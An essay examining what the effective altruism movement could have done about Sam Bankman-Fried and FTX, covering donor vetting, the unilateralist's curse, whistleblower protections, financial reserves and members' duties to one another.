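MacAskill has an obvious interest in this version, and he was speaking from memory when he dated the dispute to 2017. But if he is right about the savings, some of the people who knew Bankman-Fried's faults best still trusted him with their own money. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from Effective Ventures' board, judged the leaders more harshly. *We need an independent investigation* quotes her statement that some of them had ignored warning signs and "promoted him as a good person". MacAskill did promote him.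 When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022 and asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill texted back, "Very much so!"

In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, Ben West, who had worked at Alameda, points out that people who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper ties to Alameda. None of those who spoke up in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime. The leaders had heard that Bankman-Fried lied, kept poor accounts and had broken a promise about who owned the company. That was enough reason not to vouch for him until somebody had looked into it, even though it would not have convicted him of anything.

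### Checking donors before taking their money or praising them

Charities can investigate donors and refuse money that looks risky. Effective Ventures' new checks on larger donors rely mainly on a commercial database of legal cases and published reports of wrongdoing. Bankman-Fried would probably have passed them in 2021, when newspapers were praising him. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson doubts that the checks would have uncovered the fraud. He thinks detecting it would have taken at least an expert audit of FTX, which no charity could have demanded.

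A charity can still ask simple questions about how a donor's company is run. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he now puts more weight on oversight than on judging character, and that he had heard FTX did not have a board. Greenberg thought character mattered too, because some people may be five or ten times as likely as others to commit fraud. MacAskill largely agreed but doubted that anyone could reliably identify them. In this case both approaches would have raised doubts about Bankman-Fried, since Alameda's former staff had complained about his honesty and his bookkeeping.

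Fraud is also more common among founders and rich donors than MacAskill had assumed. He cited West's finding that 1% or 2% of the companies backed by Y Combinator are fraudulent, close to the 2% chance of scandal in the earlier example of fifty founders. Courts had ruled against about 10% of the billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of their wealth, in some kind of financial case. If a movement relied on ten such donors with independent risks, there would be a 65% chance of a ruling against at least one of them. Many of those cases may have been minor, but it would be careless for a movement to expect none.

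A charity that refuses money after checking a donor gives up the good that money would have done. Effective Ventures now gives more weight to judgements of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, so it could turn away an honest donor because of a rumour he never gets to answer. Refusing Bankman-Fried's money in 2022 would have meant giving up grants that looked sound to nearly everyone.

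Refusing to praise a donor costs much less. A charity can accept and disclose a grant without presenting the donor as an example to others. It may lose gifts from people who want recognition, but it can keep working with everyone else. Declining to praise Bankman-Fried was the most useful response the movement's leaders could have made to the warnings of 2018. It would not have protected FTX's customers or prevented the estate's claims, but outsiders would have had less reason to treat him as the face of effective altruism.

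### When the most optimistic person decides

A charity gains little by refusing a risk if another charity with the same label takes it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When several people can each take an action that affects all of them, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one. Thomas Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

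Suppose five organisations are each deciding whether to promote a donor who will disgrace them all. Each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly judging him safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one promotes him, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They can do this by sharing what they know, or by letting the group decide, for example by majority vote. People who can't consult each other can ask how good the idea would look if everyone else had rejected it, because their own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of the model, a person who is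 the only one deciding should act if they estimate the idea's value to be above zero, but if four people are deciding separately, each should act only if their estimate is above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error.

The choice of rule makes a large difference to the five organisations. The table assumes that each also has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good donor.

| Rule for the five organisations | Chance of promoting a harmful donor | Chance of rejecting a good donor |
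|---|---|---|
| Any one can go ahead | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

A vote works well here because the five make independent mistakes. But the movement's leaders did not judge Bankman-Fried independently in 2021. They had read the same flattering articles and taken comfort from the same investors, so they would probably have endorsed him by a large majority. One member of the movement estimated that November that FTX's customers had a 10% chance per year of losing money, but lowered the estimate to 5% the following March, and was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. Sharing information would have helped more than voting, because a few people had heard detailed accusations that most others had not.

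The obvious objection to such a principle, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that it favours conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imaginary vote among them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds examples such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who did great good by defying those around them. It argues that loyalty and fear of punishment already hold people back, and that a general rule of deference would only slow progress further.

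Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They accept that people in the past may have been too timid, and that the curse would then have done some good by pushing them to act. They want people to hold back more only where the pressure to act alone is stronger than the pressure to conform. Their slogan for deferring to a group, "comply in action, defy in thought", leaves people free to argue that the group is wrong.

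Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, narrows the problem further. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas that most people think are bad. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where nobody will catch a mistake later. FTX, a crypto exchange based in the Bahamas, fits that description far better than an ordinary software start-up.

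### Protecting people who raise concerns

The people who work with a wrongdoer usually notice first, but they may keep quiet if speaking up could end their careers. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his closeness to MacAskill discouraged people who hoped to work for its organisations from speaking up. Another person, who did warn others, recalled Bankman-Fried boasting that "Will and Holden would believe me over you."

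After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures gave its staff several people to take concerns to, with varying ties to the movement, and let them write to its boards anonymously. It does not promise complete secrecy, because an investigation may reveal who complained. Looking into complaints takes time and distresses people who turn out to be innocent, since some complaints are mistaken or malicious. Robinson has not seen staff abuse the system, but he has seen doubtful complaints from outsiders.

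This policy would not have been enough in 2018. Alameda's staff did not work for Effective Ventures, and Mac Aulay reached the movement's most influential people without an anonymous form. Some of them already distrusted her because of old disputes at the Centre, according to TIME. She needed somebody with no stake in either side who had a duty to investigate and write down the result. A written finding could have reached people who first met Bankman-Fried in 2021, when he was rich and the dispute was half forgotten. It would also have exposed its author to a libel suit, so somebody would have had to pay for lawyers.

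Even an excellent system would probably have missed the later theft. Halperin (2023), writing about the Mintz investigation, notes that three of the people who pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud, so one of the four would have had to confess for the system to catch it.

### Separate organisations, more public faces and money in reserve

Some remedies work even if nobody doubts the donor. The break-up of Effective Ventures, for example, means that a legal claim against one project no longer threatens the others. But each project then needs its own board, accounts and legal advice, which is a heavy burden for a small team. Robinson found it hard to recruit good board members even for two charities, and a dozen projects need many more. Separation also does little to protect a shared reputation, because most outsiders knew the projects only as part of effective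 altruism.

Having several well-known representatives should help protect the movement's reputation, since one person's disgrace would then affect less of what the public knows about it. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that effective altruism, like science, should not have a leader. In 2022 he had tried to keep the brands apart by pushing for the name "Future Fund" when Bankman-Fried wanted to call everything the FTX Foundation. But he also became an adviser to the fund, appeared on its website and praised Bankman-Fried on podcasts. When FTX collapsed, he was also on Effective Ventures' board and was the nearest thing the movement had to a spokesman, and each of these roles made the others harder.

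A movement has only limited control over who becomes famous, though. MacAskill says nobody planned to make Bankman-Fried a figurehead. Bankman-Fried started giving interviews, and journalists liked him. A single well-known advocate is also useful for attracting newcomers and speaking for the movement in a crisis. And if a movement has ten famous members instead of one, a disgrace is more likely, even if each one does less damage.

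Reserves help charities repay grants if they have to. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that Effective Ventures' British charity still had FTX money to ringfence after the collapse. Lightcone had spent nearly all of its $4 million. If it had kept back a fifth, it would have had $800,000 towards its $1.7 million settlement, but it would have done a fifth less work. Complete protection would have meant leaving the whole grant unspent for years, since a bankruptcy estate can usually reclaim payments going back at least two years. A modest reserve is worth having, especially when most of a charity's income comes from one young company, but it isn't worth the lost work when the donor is very unlikely to fail.

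### A rule against fraud that no estimate can override

The remaining remedy is to rule out fraud and other serious wrongdoing, however much good the money might do. People who are tempted to cheat for a good cause are poor judges of the chance of getting caught and the harm to everyone else. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that even someone who cares only about consequences should follow such a rule, because a calculation in which a grave wrong comes out best is almost certainly mistaken. The rule also forbids the rare fraud that would do more good than harm, but nobody can identify such a case in advance, so the rule sacrifices very little.

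Getting people to obey such rules is harder. Years before FTX, someone shared on Facebook an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that humans should not let ends justify means. According to MacAskill, Bankman-Fried commented that this was obvious.

Bankman-Fried may never have weighed the costs and benefits of fraud, so there may have been no calculation for the rule to override. MacAskill looked for evidence of one after the collapse and found none. He cites *Why They Do It*, in which Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School reports that white-collar criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits. They tend to drift into crime without much thought, in places where nobody corrects them. If so, preaching honesty will do less than hiring an auditor and keeping customers' money in a separate account. MacAskill also used to assume that people who gave away their income and ate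 no meat would be unusually honest, but he now expects effective altruists to be about average.

### When protecting the name does harm

A serious objection to this approach is that almost anything bold could embarrass somebody. A charity that tries a new treatment may harm patients, and a researcher who warns of a danger early may look foolish for years. If members have a duty to protect the group's name, each has grounds to object to what the others do. That comes close to giving everyone a veto, and under a veto the five organisations rejected a good donor 58% of the time. The losses would be hard to see, because nobody hears about the projects that timid colleagues talked someone out of starting.

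Such a duty would also silence the people a movement most needs to hear. If Mac Aulay had published her accusations in 2018, newspapers might have written about a scandal in effective altruism, so a member who put the movement's reputation first would have told her to keep quiet. Founders who had made an honest mistake would also have more reason to hide it, and fraud often begins with hiding a loss.

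People in the movement have argued for something close to this. In the comments on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX*, a reader with 20 years' experience at a multinational company warned effective altruists not to say they should have done better, because the public would take it as an admission of guilt. The reader thought they should say instead that Bankman-Fried had defrauded them too. Another reader replied that outsiders would not believe this without evidence, and that the more the movement protested its innocence, the guiltier it would look.

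The objection is a good one against any general duty to protect the brand, because effective altruism exists to do good and its reputation matters only as a means to that. In the earlier example, fifty risky ventures were well worth starting despite a 64% chance of at least one scandal. A movement unwilling to risk a scandal would have started none of them.

### A narrower duty

Members can have more limited duties to one another. They should not deceive people, break the law in serious ways or gamble with other people's money without their consent, and they should promptly disclose anything that goes wrong. They do not owe one another success or good publicity. Under this rule, a founder who loses his investors' money on a risk they understood has done nothing wrong, and other members should be willing to work with him again. Hiding the loss would be misconduct, even if he later won the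 money back. Members who report a concern in good faith have done their duty, even if the report makes the movement look bad.

By this standard, Alameda's crypto trading losses in 2018 called for no action by anyone else, but the claim that Bankman-Fried was misreporting numbers to investors called for an investigation, even though nobody could yet prove it. FTX's later success should not have settled the matter, because getting rich is not evidence that a person has stopped lying.

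Other cases are harder, such as chaotic accounts, which may reflect inexperience or may be a way to avoid knowing how bad things are. It helps to ask whose money is at stake. Poor records in a firm that trades only its owner's savings are mostly the owner's problem, but Alameda used other people's money from the start, including a loan of $110 million in crypto from Tallinn. Leaders can use the rule to choose which accusations to investigate, but they still have to decide whom to believe, and an inquiry may end without an answer.

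Honesty is not enough when a mistake could be catastrophic. Armstrong discusses scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them. They may have been entirely open and law-abiding, but an escaped virus would have harmed people who never agreed to the experiment. Someone in that position should follow the principle of conformity and seek wider agreement before going ahead. In 1974 American biologists paused some of their recombinant DNA work until they had agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the following year.

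Outsiders may ignore the distinction. Critics blamed effective altruism for Sam Altman's dismissal even though it was lawful. Members who follow the narrower rule will still be harmed by some of each other's honest failures, and they should accept this so that they can all take risks.

### Policing the name or letting it go

A group that wants to keep its shared name can set standards and expel people who break them. The chemical industry's programme suggests that even loose standards can help. But effective altruism would first need a way to decide who belongs, and then someone to judge its richest members. Judging them would have been difficult in 2022, because Bankman-Fried's fund, which Beckstead ran, gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill, by TIME's calculation. Independent judges would need income that no large donor could cut off. They would also make mistakes,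 and a fraud they had approved would damage the movement more than one they had never examined.

The alternative is to loosen the shared identity, so that organisations use their own names, find their own funders and are judged separately by the public. Many members began dropping the label after FTX. But organisations that do this lose the benefits of a shared name. It helps newcomers find their way from a book to a local group and then to a job, lets a small, unknown charity benefit from a large one's credibility, and gives strangers a reason to trust each other and exchange information. Organisations that no longer share a name may also be slower to warn one another about a bad donor.

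Dropping the movement's name works only if it reflects a real separation. A charity that uses another name but depends on the same few funders is still exposed to their bankruptcy, and critics who discover the connection may accuse the charity of hiding it. Using a separate name and publishing the list of donors is safer.

Much of the AI safety field loses little by dropping the effective altruism name, because a laboratory that tests AI models can explain its work without mentioning the movement. But a student group that exists to introduce people to effective altruism can't drop the name without giving up its purpose. Its reputation will still depend on what other effective altruists do, so it has the most to gain from common standards.
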